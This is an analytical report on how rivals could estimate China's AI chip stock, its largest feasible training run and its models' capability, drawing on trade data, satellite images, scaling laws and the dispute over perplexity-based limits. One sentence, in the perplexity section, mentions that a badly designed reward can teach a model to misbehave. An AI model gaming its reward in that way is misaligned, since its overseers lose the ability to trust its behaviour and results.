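If the errors in legal imports and domestic chips are independent, they alone give the residual a range of roughly 20,000 to 590,000. The choice of ratings adds an error larger than the residual itself. A negative residual would mean that the total is too low, that one of the subtracted items is too high, or that the total and the subtracted items don't cover the same things.

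Epoch AI's own numbers imply a different residual, about 400,000 H100e. It describes 300,000 H100e as about a quarter of what China bought legally or made, which puts those two items at about 1.2 million. Epoch AI's chip-sales data leave out Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin, Hygon and several smaller makers, which together have about 160,000 H100e in Zakaria's count. That omission probably explains most of the difference.

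Some chips are in neither list. Epoch AI excludes gaming processors, though some AI developers use them, and any in the official total would be mistaken for smuggled chips after the subtraction. Zakaria does not remove chips that have worn out. It is also unclear how many smuggled chips the official total includes. Selling them is not illegal in China, as Epoch AI notes, so a large data centre has little reason to hide them from the government. But a survey of computing centres could easily miss a few chips in a university laboratory.

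The rival could also compare the declared total with the sum of legal imports, domestic chips and Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e. That sum is 2.03 million, 26 per cent above the declared total. The gap of over 400,000 H100e could suggest that China is hiding chips, but its size depends on the estimate of domestic production. At the low end of that estimate, the sum falls to 1.68 million and the gap almost disappears. The data could therefore support an official who wanted to accuse China of cheating or one who wanted to show that export controls were working.

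### What a precise total would give away

If inspectors verified a declaration to within 2 per cent under a strict definition, most of the uncertainty about the total would be gone. Legal imports are already known fairly well, and Washington can ask Nvidia for better data than outsiders have. Subtracting legal imports from the total would then give a reliable figure for smuggled and domestic chips combined, about 1.15 million H100e in this example. With that figure, a narrower estimate for either group would also narrow the estimate for the other.

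Chinese chipmakers may disclose the missing production data themselves. Several plan to sell shares to the public, and Zakaria expects their prospectuses to reveal more about how many chips they ship. Once domestic production was known, the residual would become a usable measure of smuggling. US officials could use it to judge whether a crackdown had worked or a large route remained undiscovered. China's declaration would have helped reveal the scale of smuggling without mentioning it, an example of the mosaic effect.

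The same subtraction can reveal the output of domestic factories. Suppose, for illustration, that a verified total rises by 600,000 H100e in a year, that legal imports were 100,000, and that smuggling was between 100,000 and 200,000. Domestic chips must then have added between 300,000 and 400,000 H100e, or roughly 390,000 to 520,000 chips at Zakaria's conversion of 0.77 H100e per Ascend 910C. If the rival also knows from equipment or wafer supplies that the factories started processing enough silicon for a million chips, it can infer that only 39 to 52 per cent became working, installed processors.

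Such a figure would interest Washington because US controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to keep Chinese output low. SemiAnalysis describes yields (the share of chips that work) as poor at SMIC, the company that makes Huawei's processors. Published estimates of what SMIC could produce vary widely. Huxiu says SMIC's advanced lines can make about 2.6 million AI chips a year, over three times SemiAnalysis' figure for Huawei's 2025 shipments. A low result from the subtraction could mean that yields were poor or that working processors were waiting for memory. Epoch AI expects a lack of foreign memory to hold Huawei back through 2028. In either case, Washington would learn how tightly production was constrained.

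Two totals from different dates would reveal more than a single total. A mistake about how many chips Nvidia sold China in 2021 affects both totals equally, so it cancels out when the analyst subtracts the earlier from the later. Errors from ambiguous ratings also cancel out, as long as operators keep using the same ratings for the chips they already have.

### Satellite images and electricity

Trade and production data cover the whole country, while satellite images let an analyst check part of a total against particular buildings. Analysts usually estimate a data centre's power and convert it into H100e based on the chips it probably uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* applies this method to large sites around the world.

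Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows one campus in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, where Huawei runs its own chips. Cooling equipment on the roof or beside a building indicates how much power the servers inside can use. In June 2025, coloured traces left by spinning fans in an image showed that the first building was running. In March 2026, Epoch AI saw water vapour above that building but none above a second, where a crane was still standing. By May, the second building had moving fans and cars parked outside. Epoch AI's estimate for the campus rose from 19,000 H100e in June 2025 to 81,000 H100e in August 2026, when it estimated 170 MW of power for computing equipment.

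The images do not show what is in the racks. Epoch AI multiplied the capacity of the buildings by 76 per cent, a reported rack occupancy rate for the surrounding district, so its estimate partly depends on local reporting. The conversion from power to chips is also uncertain. Horinger needs about 2.1 kW per H100e on these estimates. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, which covers another campus in Inner Mongolia, lists 221 MW for 123,000 H100e, or 1.8 kW each. Epoch AI's projections imply about 3.6 kW per H100e for another Horinger building, which it expects to open in early 2028 with a newer Huawei chip. An analyst who knew the power exactly but not the chip could misjudge the computing capacity by a factor of two, and by more if the building held smuggled Blackwells.

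Still, it is useful to check a local total against known sites. A June 2026 article on the website of China's National Bureau of Statistics gave Hohhot's computing capacity as over 125,000 PFLOPS, 96 per cent of it intelligent computing. The intelligent share is about 121,000 H100e if the figure is in dense FP16. Epoch AI listed about 41,000 H100e at Horinger at the time, so an analyst would look for other sites in the city that together hold roughly 80,000. Finding no large ones would be a reason to doubt the local total.

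The ministry also publishes regional shares. According to ITHome's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026), the west had 32.6 per cent of intelligent capacity in June 2026. That is about 720,000 H100e at dense ratings. Smaller totals like this reveal more to rivals than a national total because they are easier to check against images.

Satellite images are much less useful for the rest of the country. Horinger and the VNET campus together have about 204,000 H100e, 8 per cent of the ministry's September 2026 total. Many of China's centres are small, and a satellite image of an ordinary office building would not reveal a few hundred chips inside. Images also don't show who is using a site. Epoch AI lists ByteDance only as the possible owner and user of the chips at the VNET campus.

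Electricity data could fill some of these gaps. At Horinger's 2.1 kW per H100e, the official stock at the end of 2025 would need about 3.4 GW if it all ran at once. That is well under one per cent of China's electricity use, so it would not show up in national statistics, but it might in meter readings from individual sites. These readings would also help to estimate fleet utilisation, because idle chips draw less power than busy ones. Planned capacity is no substitute for them because it can far exceed what is running. In Ulanqab, where VNET has its campus, Huxiu reports 12.5 GW of operating and planned data centres, against about 1.2 GW online in 2025.

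### Reasons to report too much or too little

A national total can be inaccurate even if the national government isn't trying to deceive anyone. According to Huxiu, local governments judge their computing projects by investment, racks and PFLOPS, while the companies that might use the centres care about costs and hours of use. A local official therefore benefits from a large figure even if the chips are idle. Some of the low utilisation in Chinese reports could even come from counting chips that were never installed.

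Beijing can catch some of this exaggeration. According to ITHome, Gao Wen, who directs the state-backed Pengcheng Laboratory, said in July 2026 that a live database for the NDA covered 70 per cent of the country's computing resources and showed the operating status of each centre. Foreign analysts have no access to it. The national government might also have its own reasons to report a high number, such as to suggest that US export controls have failed.

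AI companies, by contrast, have an incentive to understate the computation they use. Corvino thinks Chinese labs do this because a low figure makes their engineers look efficient and hides how many restricted chips they need. A company that trains on smuggled chips has another reason to disclose little.

Under an agreement, a cap would give states a reason to declare too few chips, but a rule that everyone cut their stock by the same percentage would give them a reason to declare too many, because they could count nonexistent chips toward the cut. So a national hardware total built from local governments' reports is more likely to be too high, at least before any cap exists, while a total of training computation built from labs' reports is more likely to be too low.

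## Estimating the largest training run a country could carry out

If every AI chip in China worked on one model for three months, the training run would be about six times the size of the largest one known anywhere. This upper limit is based on the ministry's June 2026 total of 2.2 million H100e at dense ratings. But most of these chips are serving users, belong to competing firms, or sit in small centres that would be hard to connect, so the analyst has to estimate what share could work on a single model at once. The published evidence suggests 1 to 4 per cent in ordinary conditions, and more if a government made firms pool their hardware.

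### The formula

training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s × training utilisation × seconds

"Chips" here means only the chips in the run. Assume 35 per cent utilisation, 90 days (7.78 million seconds) and the round peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s. Each H100e then contributes:

10^15 FLOP/s × 0.35 × 7.78 million seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP

The table applies this to three assumed shares of the stock. Its last column also assumes that the leading developer controls 15 per cent of the country's chips. For comparison, OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

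| Share of stock in the run | H100e | Training FLOP | What the leading developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 44,000 | 1.2 × 10^26 | put about an eighth of its chips on one model |
| 5% | 110,000 | 3 × 10^26 | put a third of its chips on one model |
| 15% | 330,000 | 9 × 10^26 | stop everything else it does |

The estimate also depends on utilisation, and 35 per cent is probably generous for China. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Their range is for the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with the same peak rate but slower connections between chips. At 15 per cent utilisation, the middle case falls from 3 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks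 and learns from its successes, uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 per cent for it in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix.

A run of 180 days would double every figure in the table. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. But a developer will only want to train for so long, because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and algorithms.

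### Comparison with known runs

*AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, which the US company xAI released in 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. Anthropic's runs are smaller than many outsiders assumed. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many took far less.

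| Model | Training FLOP | H100e needed for 90 days | Share of 2.2 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | nearly 10^27 | 367,000 | 17% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 184,000 | 8% |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10^26 | under 37,000 | under 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 1,500 | 0.07% |

China would therefore need an exceptional effort to match GPT-6 Astra's training compute, but a run as large as those for most of the 2026 Claude models would take under 2 per cent of its chips. McCandlish's statement does not rule out larger runs. In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest releases, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26.

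A larger stock of chips does not always lead to a larger training run. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had far more chips by the time it trained GPT-5. OpenAI was getting better returns from reinforcement learning but could not yet scale it up to the size of GPT-4.5's training. The formula estimates the largest run a country could carry out, and the country's developers may choose a much smaller one.

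When a developer discloses too little about a training run, Epoch AI estimates the compute from the model's benchmark scores, as it has for some Chinese models. Using such an estimate to infer the model's capability would be circular.

### Why one run gets so few of the chips

Some of the chips in a national total may not be running yet. Epoch AI estimates that sellers had delivered the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, but that only 16 million were operating if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. If China's June 2026 total included chips as soon as they were imported, and installation took one quarter, only the 1,882 EFLOPS it had in March would have been operating in June, which is 14 per cent less than the total.

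The working chips are then divided among many companies. According to Epoch AI, the five US developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, serves cloud customers or belongs to smaller developers. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but its laboratory DeepMind probably used slightly less than half of Google's share.

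The most detailed breakdown of China's compute is in Corvino's estimate of the country's AI workload. It puts the training pool at 128,000 H100e, which is 5.8 per cent of the June 2026 total and could complete a training run of about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. But in Corvino's estimate, this pool is shared by five major companies (ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent), ten mid-sized laboratories and five state or military-adjacent organisations, and also covers video models, image models and driving simulation. Even if the five major companies split the entire pool equally, each would have 25,600 H100e, enough for a 90-day run of about 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

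The 5 per cent case would take 238 million H100e-hours, four-fifths of the 298 million that Corvino estimates the whole country uses for training in a year. The 15 per cent case would take all the training compute and almost half of the 431,000 H100e that Corvino assigns to inference.

A government could move chips from inference to training, and companies already do the reverse between runs. About 2.2 million of the 2.8 million H100e in Corvino's stock are outside both pools, and a government might hope to use them to enlarge a run without reducing inference. But some of those chips are in transit, and the idle chips in Chinese computing centres are mostly of lesser brands. Corvino thinks Chinese developers need their best chips, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells, for training.

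DeepSeek's V3 is a documented example of how small a run can be. DeepSeek disclosed that V3 took 2.788 million H800-hours, equivalent to about 1,300 chips working for 90 days. At 35 per cent utilisation, that is about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 4 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues estimate for R1, which DeepSeek built on V3. Even with the 50 per cent that Corvino adds for likely under-reporting, V3 would need less than 0.1 per cent of China's June 2026 stock.

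Chinese developers have since become more ambitious. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a delivery company outside Corvino's top five, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips. If all of them were Ascend 910Cs, at 0.77 H100e each, the cluster would total 38,500 H100e, or 1.7 per cent of the stock, which is close to the 2 per cent case.

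### What companies spend on experiments

Even the chips that a company reserves for research mostly do something other than train its next released model. Researchers try out ideas on small models, generate artificial training data, and train models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu estimated the share of research and development (R&D) compute spending that went to the final training runs of released models:

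| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, had to disclose their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu divided each model's estimated FLOP by the chips' peak rate and utilisation to get chip-hours, then multiplied those by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. They compared the resulting training costs with the disclosed spending. The ranges are wide, and one video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for much of MiniMax's higher share of spending on these training runs. Without it, the company's median share is about 12 per cent.

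These percentages cover all the final runs in a year, so the largest run has a smaller share. They are also shares of spending, and experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, so the final runs' share of operations is probably somewhat higher.

Z.ai's final runs cost about $27 million in total, which is small by national standards. At $2 per chip-hour and 25 per cent utilisation, that pays for about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the compute in the 2 per cent case. A country could have dozens of companies like Z.ai and a large stock of chips without training a frontier-sized model.

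Anthropic's compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish such information regularly. Anthropic estimated that in one week in July, safety work took 6 per cent of its R&D compute and AI-driven research about 12 per cent, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports. A rival can't work out the size of the largest training run from any of these figures.

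They do allow a rough estimate of the share, if Chinese companies resemble American ones. Suppose that the leading developer has 15 per cent of the country's chips, spends 65 per cent of its compute on R&D, and uses 10 per cent of that for final runs:

0.15 × 0.65 × 0.10 ≈ 1%

This is an average over the year. If the developer did all its final training in one 90-day run, it could use about four times as many chips, or 4 per cent of the national stock. The largest run would then be between 6 × 10^25 and 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Corvino's figures suggest a value in the lower part of this range.

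How a country's companies divide their compute among uses could change quickly under an agreement to slow AI development. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies publish how they use their compute, perhaps every two weeks. In its hypothetical example of an unrestricted company, 64 per cent of compute goes to capabilities R&D, 19 per cent to serving customers, and 7 per cent is idle. In a second example, where the company has accepted restrictions, capabilities R&D takes 20 per cent. The company could have the same number of chips in both cases, so a rival who knew only that number would miss the change.

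### Two countries with the same total

Two countries with the same number of H100e can differ greatly in what they can train. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* illustrates this using two imaginary countries with 2 million H100e each.

| | Nvidiana | Huaweiopolis |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier chips | 300,000, in a handful of connected data centres | 50,000, scattered over several clusters |
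| Middle tier | 600,000 H100s and H800s | 450,000 older Nvidia and Chinese chips |
| Older and weaker chips | 650,000 | about 6.5 million |
| Physical chips in total | about 1.55 million | about 7 million |

If each country spreads its frontier chips evenly over five sites, and each of these chips counts as 2.5 H100e, as a Blackwell does, then one site in Nvidiana has 150,000 H100e and can do a training run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. One site in Huaweiopolis has 25,000 H100e and can do 7 × 10^25 FLOP in the same time. The difference is sixfold, before allowing for lower utilisation.

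Utilisation would probably be lower in Huaweiopolis because of its chips' memory and connections. A chip's arithmetic units sit idle if its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it can fetch stored numbers, is too low. ChinaTalk gives bandwidths of 3.2 terabytes per second for Huawei's Ascend 910C, up to 4.8 for the H100's generation, 8 for Blackwell and over 22 for Nvidia's newest chips, Vera Rubin.

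Memory used to matter mainly for inference, but it now matters more for training as well. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from a great many answers that it first has to generate, and generating answers is inference. Until the reasoning models of late 2024, developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Counting peak arithmetic misses much of that improvement.

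The connections between chips limit how many can usefully work together. In the usual training method, each group of chips processes different data and calculates how to adjust the parameters, and the groups must combine their adjustments before the next step. Data moves more slowly between chips than within them. Eight Blackwell chips can read from their own memory at a total of 64 terabytes per second but exchange data at only 14.4. A country that needs four weak chips to replace one strong chip has to send more data over these slower connections, so each added chip brings less benefit than the last.

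It is better to represent weak chips in the formula with a lower utilisation than to leave them out. ChinaTalk's conclusion that Huaweiopolis cannot train the next generation of frontier models, and that more chips won't close the gap, is probably too strong. Huawei compensates for weaker chips with better networking. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* describes a system that uses 6,912 optical modules to connect 384 Ascend chips directly to each other. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training, but thinks they can train on domestic chips at a higher cost.

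The number format can widen the gap between the two countries further. Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, but chips of the H100's generation can't. ChinaTalk notes that developers have begun to train models in this format. Stocks of the two generations with equal FP16 totals would then differ in training capacity.

### Training across several sites

The size of the largest sites also limits the run. Huawei's Horinger campus, with 81,000 H100e, could do about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 35 per cent utilisation. The VNET campus, with 123,000, could do 3.3 × 10^26. The 15 per cent case would need more chips than the two campuses have combined. The United States has much larger sites. Epoch AI puts Horinger at 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. That implies Colossus 2 has roughly 1.2 million H100e, over half of China's official total.

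A developer can get around the limit of a single site by connecting several. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, most American companies would have had to do this to reach 10^27 FLOP, and they held back partly because training across several data centres is less efficient.

The loss depends on how much data the sites exchange and how often. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and the adjustment to each one takes 16 bits. An exchange is then 16 trillion bits, which takes 16 seconds over a link that carries a trillion bits per second. If the chips work for 20 seconds and then wait for the exchange, they work 56 per cent of the time, and utilisation falls from 35 to 19 per cent. If they exchange only after every 200 seconds of work, utilisation is 32 per cent. But the copies of the model at different sites drift apart between exchanges, so the model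 may learn less from the same number of operations.

Even an inefficient connection can be worth having. Take four sites with 80,000 H100e each:

| Arrangement | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|
| One site alone | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| Four sites, working 56% of the time | 4.8 × 10^26 |
| Four sites at 98% of single-site efficiency | 8.5 × 10^26 |

The 98 per cent efficiency figure comes from Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, which reports a claim about a Chinese research network connecting 40 cities over about 2,000 kilometres. Introl sells data centre services, and its article does not establish that anyone has trained a frontier model over the network at that efficiency. An analyst should treat the figure as an optimistic upper limit.

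Connecting hundreds of small centres would be much harder. If China's 500-odd AI computing centres held the entire official stock, they would average only 4,400 H100e each, and a run using 330,000 H100e would need 75 centres of that size. The centres also contain different makes of chip, so faster chips would often have to wait for slower ones.

Remote compute, which a count by location leaves out, can make the largest run bigger than the domestic stock suggests.

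### Declaring training computation instead of chips

If a state declared the total FLOP it used for training in a year, a rival could skip most of the steps in this section.

| Step | If the state declares its chips | If the state declares its training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Convert ratings to H100e | needed | skipped |
| Remove idle and uninstalled chips | needed | skipped |
| Separate training from inference | needed | skipped, if "training" has a clear definition |
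| Assume a utilisation and a duration | needed | skipped |
| Divide the total among firms and runs | needed | still needed |

A declared total for training compute would narrow the range considerably. Corvino's 298 million H100e-hours correspond to about 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP at 35 per cent utilisation. If China declared that figure for a year, no run within the year could have been larger. The ceiling calculated from the chip stock is 16 times as high, at 6 × 10^27 FLOP, for a run of only 90 days. However, a low training total is no evidence that a country lacks the chips for a much larger run, so the stock figure is still useful to a worried rival because it shows what the country could do next year if it changed its priorities.

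A rival still cannot tell from the national total how large the biggest run was. If one developer used 80 per cent of the 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP on a single model, that model took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If 20 developers split the total equally and each used 15 per cent of its share for a single final run, the largest model took less than 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest run differs by a factor of about 100 between the two cases, although the declared total is the same.

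A definition of training would need to specify whether it includes experiments, synthetic data generation and the answers a model produces during reinforcement learning. Much of this work is technically inference, though its purpose is to improve a model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's own account of how pretraining and reinforcement learning contribute to its models. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research even if single runs stay below 10^26 FLOP. A narrow definition would leave out much of the work that makes those smaller runs effective.

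Annual totals can also split one model's training compute between two declarations. Nesov suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic both keep pretraining existing models instead of always starting from scratch. A developer could train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in one year and another 3 × 10^26 in the next, and neither annual total would include the full 6 × 10^26 used for that model.

A rival could try to narrow the range by subtracting the compute used to train the models it knows about. Suppose published Chinese models account for 5 × 10^25 of the declared 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The remaining 3.3 × 10^26 could have gone to thousands of experiments at 20 companies, or mostly to one unreleased model.

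## Estimating model capability from training compute

To judge how good a country's best model is, an analyst first estimates the model's effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference date. On plausible assumptions, an analyst using outside estimates of the country's chip stock can estimate effective compute to within a factor of about 5.4 either way. An exact chip count would reduce that factor only to about 5.0. Predicting what the model can do from its effective compute adds further errors.

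### From computation to predicted error

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the basic finding: loss falls predictably as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of data and the computation. A common form of the scaling law is

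L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters and the third is the penalty for having too little data. Researchers train many small models and fit the five constants to the results.

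In 2022, DeepMind researchers published a fit based on the experiments behind their Chinchilla model, with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters trained on D tokens requires roughly 6 × N × D operations. For any amount of computation, one can then find the N and D that give the lowest loss.

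| Training FLOP | Best number of parameters | Best number of tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 41 billion | 4 trillion | 1.91 |
| 10^25 | 117 billion | 14 trillion | 1.85 |
| 10^26 | 330 billion | 50 trillion | 1.80 |
| 10^27 | 935 billion | 180 trillion | 1.77 |

The analyst doesn't need to know how a developer divided its compute between model size and data. With 10^26 FLOP, a model of 100 billion parameters trained on 167 trillion tokens would have a predicted loss of 1.81, almost the same as with the best split. The constants are a bigger problem because they reflect one laboratory's methods and data in 2022, and a Chinese developer's constants in 2026 are probably secret. The formula also assumes that the developer has enough fresh text.

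Even a tenfold error in estimated training compute changes the predicted loss by only a few hundredths, but a small difference in loss often corresponds to a sizable difference in ability.

### The dispute over perplexity

Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. A loss of 1.80 corresponds to a perplexity of e^1.80, or about 6, the same as guessing among six equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a common yardstick for AI developers. He published OpenAI's own measurements and acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Under his proposal, developers would adopt common limits based partly on loss, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

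According to 机器之心, Pachocki's reasons were that loss summarises broad ability in one number, does not reach a ceiling as ordinary benchmarks do, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. Loss could therefore give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for yet.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss figures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but objects to using it as the basis for a limit. One objection is that it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale:

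| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 is much more capable. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. For example, they could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining and recover the lost performance in later training. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives an extreme example: a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, no matter how capable it is. A state that wanted to appear weaker could use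 subtler versions of this. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers into heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave.

Ivanov tested how much capability can change at a given perplexity, using 19 open-weight reasoning models (ones whose weights anyone can download) released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the perplexity of each underlying pretrained model on text newer than its training data, then fitted the ECI score to perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. A cap on perplexity might therefore still leave progress at about half its pace, with a 95 per cent range of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to closed models, or whether it would hold if a cap gave developers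 more reason to improve everything else.

The relationship between loss and capability also changes over time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times faster. Capability scores didn't speed up nearly as much. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that in the preceding years, loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but the models improved greatly. An analyst who had fitted capability to loss on data up to 2025 would have badly misjudged capability in 2026. Some of the acceleration could be a measurement artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects, since OpenAI tested its models on a small set of its own code.

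The two companies' figures aren't comparable with each other either, because the companies measured loss on different text. Anthropic reports 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and OpenAI reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. States could declare comparable losses only after agreeing on a test text and keeping it out of training data. A rival needs no declaration for Chinese models with open weights, because it can download them and measure the loss itself, as Ivanov did.

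### Better algorithms

Kaplan thinks training compute is a much worse guide to capability than loss, because better algorithms have produced most of the recent gains. According to 机器之心, he expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP. Sam McCandlish's figures for the 2026 Claude models support this. Most are below that amount, even though, as backslashN points out, they include reinforcement learning.

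Software progress, as Epoch AI uses the term, includes better data as well as better algorithms. The estimates of its rate that Barnett collected in *The Closing Window* range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At those rates, a training run of 10^26 FLOP one year after the reference date would have an effective compute of between 3 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^27 FLOP.

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. Matching an existing model's ability can take much less compute than reaching a new one, so estimates based on catching up tend to be higher. Estimates also depend on the size of the training run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was worth a 6-fold increase in compute in runs of 10^15 FLOP and a 28-fold increase at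 10^17, and the researchers extrapolated to about 91-fold at the scale where developers introduced it.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that some innovations bring little or no benefit in small training runs. An analyst who assumes that a smaller Chinese run gains as much from them as a US company's largest runs could therefore overestimate the Chinese model's capability.

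Developers also differ in training efficiency at any given time. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, but has no access to their data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has asked for regulation of large developers to start at 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26.

A chip total is a weak guide to how fast algorithms will improve. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 and estimated the computation used to develop each one. The requirements of the more compute-intensive innovations doubled every year, but Barnett concluded that caps on computation alone were unlikely to slow innovation dramatically. Future progress may also be uneven. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against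 a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

### Computation spent at inference

Training figures also leave out the computation a finished model uses when it runs for longer or makes several attempts. On many reasoning benchmarks, raising the success rate from 20 to 80 per cent takes roughly a hundred times more inference computation. A declaration of the chip stock covers the hardware but not how much of it is used on each problem.

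A country with a weaker model and plenty of chips can match a stronger model on some tasks if it is willing to do far fewer of them. Rivals can use the country's chip stock to estimate the limit on how much difficult work its models can do in a day, but they can infer little from it about the hardest problem those models can solve.

Capability scores depend on inference as well as training. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested its Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. Comparing those scores as if they measured only the models would favour Claude.

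### Distillation from foreign models

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the stronger model was trained in another country, the compute used to train it doesn't appear in the total for the developer's country.

Suppose a Chinese developer collects 10 million answers of 5,000 tokens each, and its model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, as DeepSeek-V3 does. Training on those 50 billion tokens takes

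6 × 37 billion × 50 billion ≈ 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP

This is about 0.3 per cent of the computation for V3, far too little for an analyst to notice in a national total. The model's gain would depend on the answers and on how good it was before.

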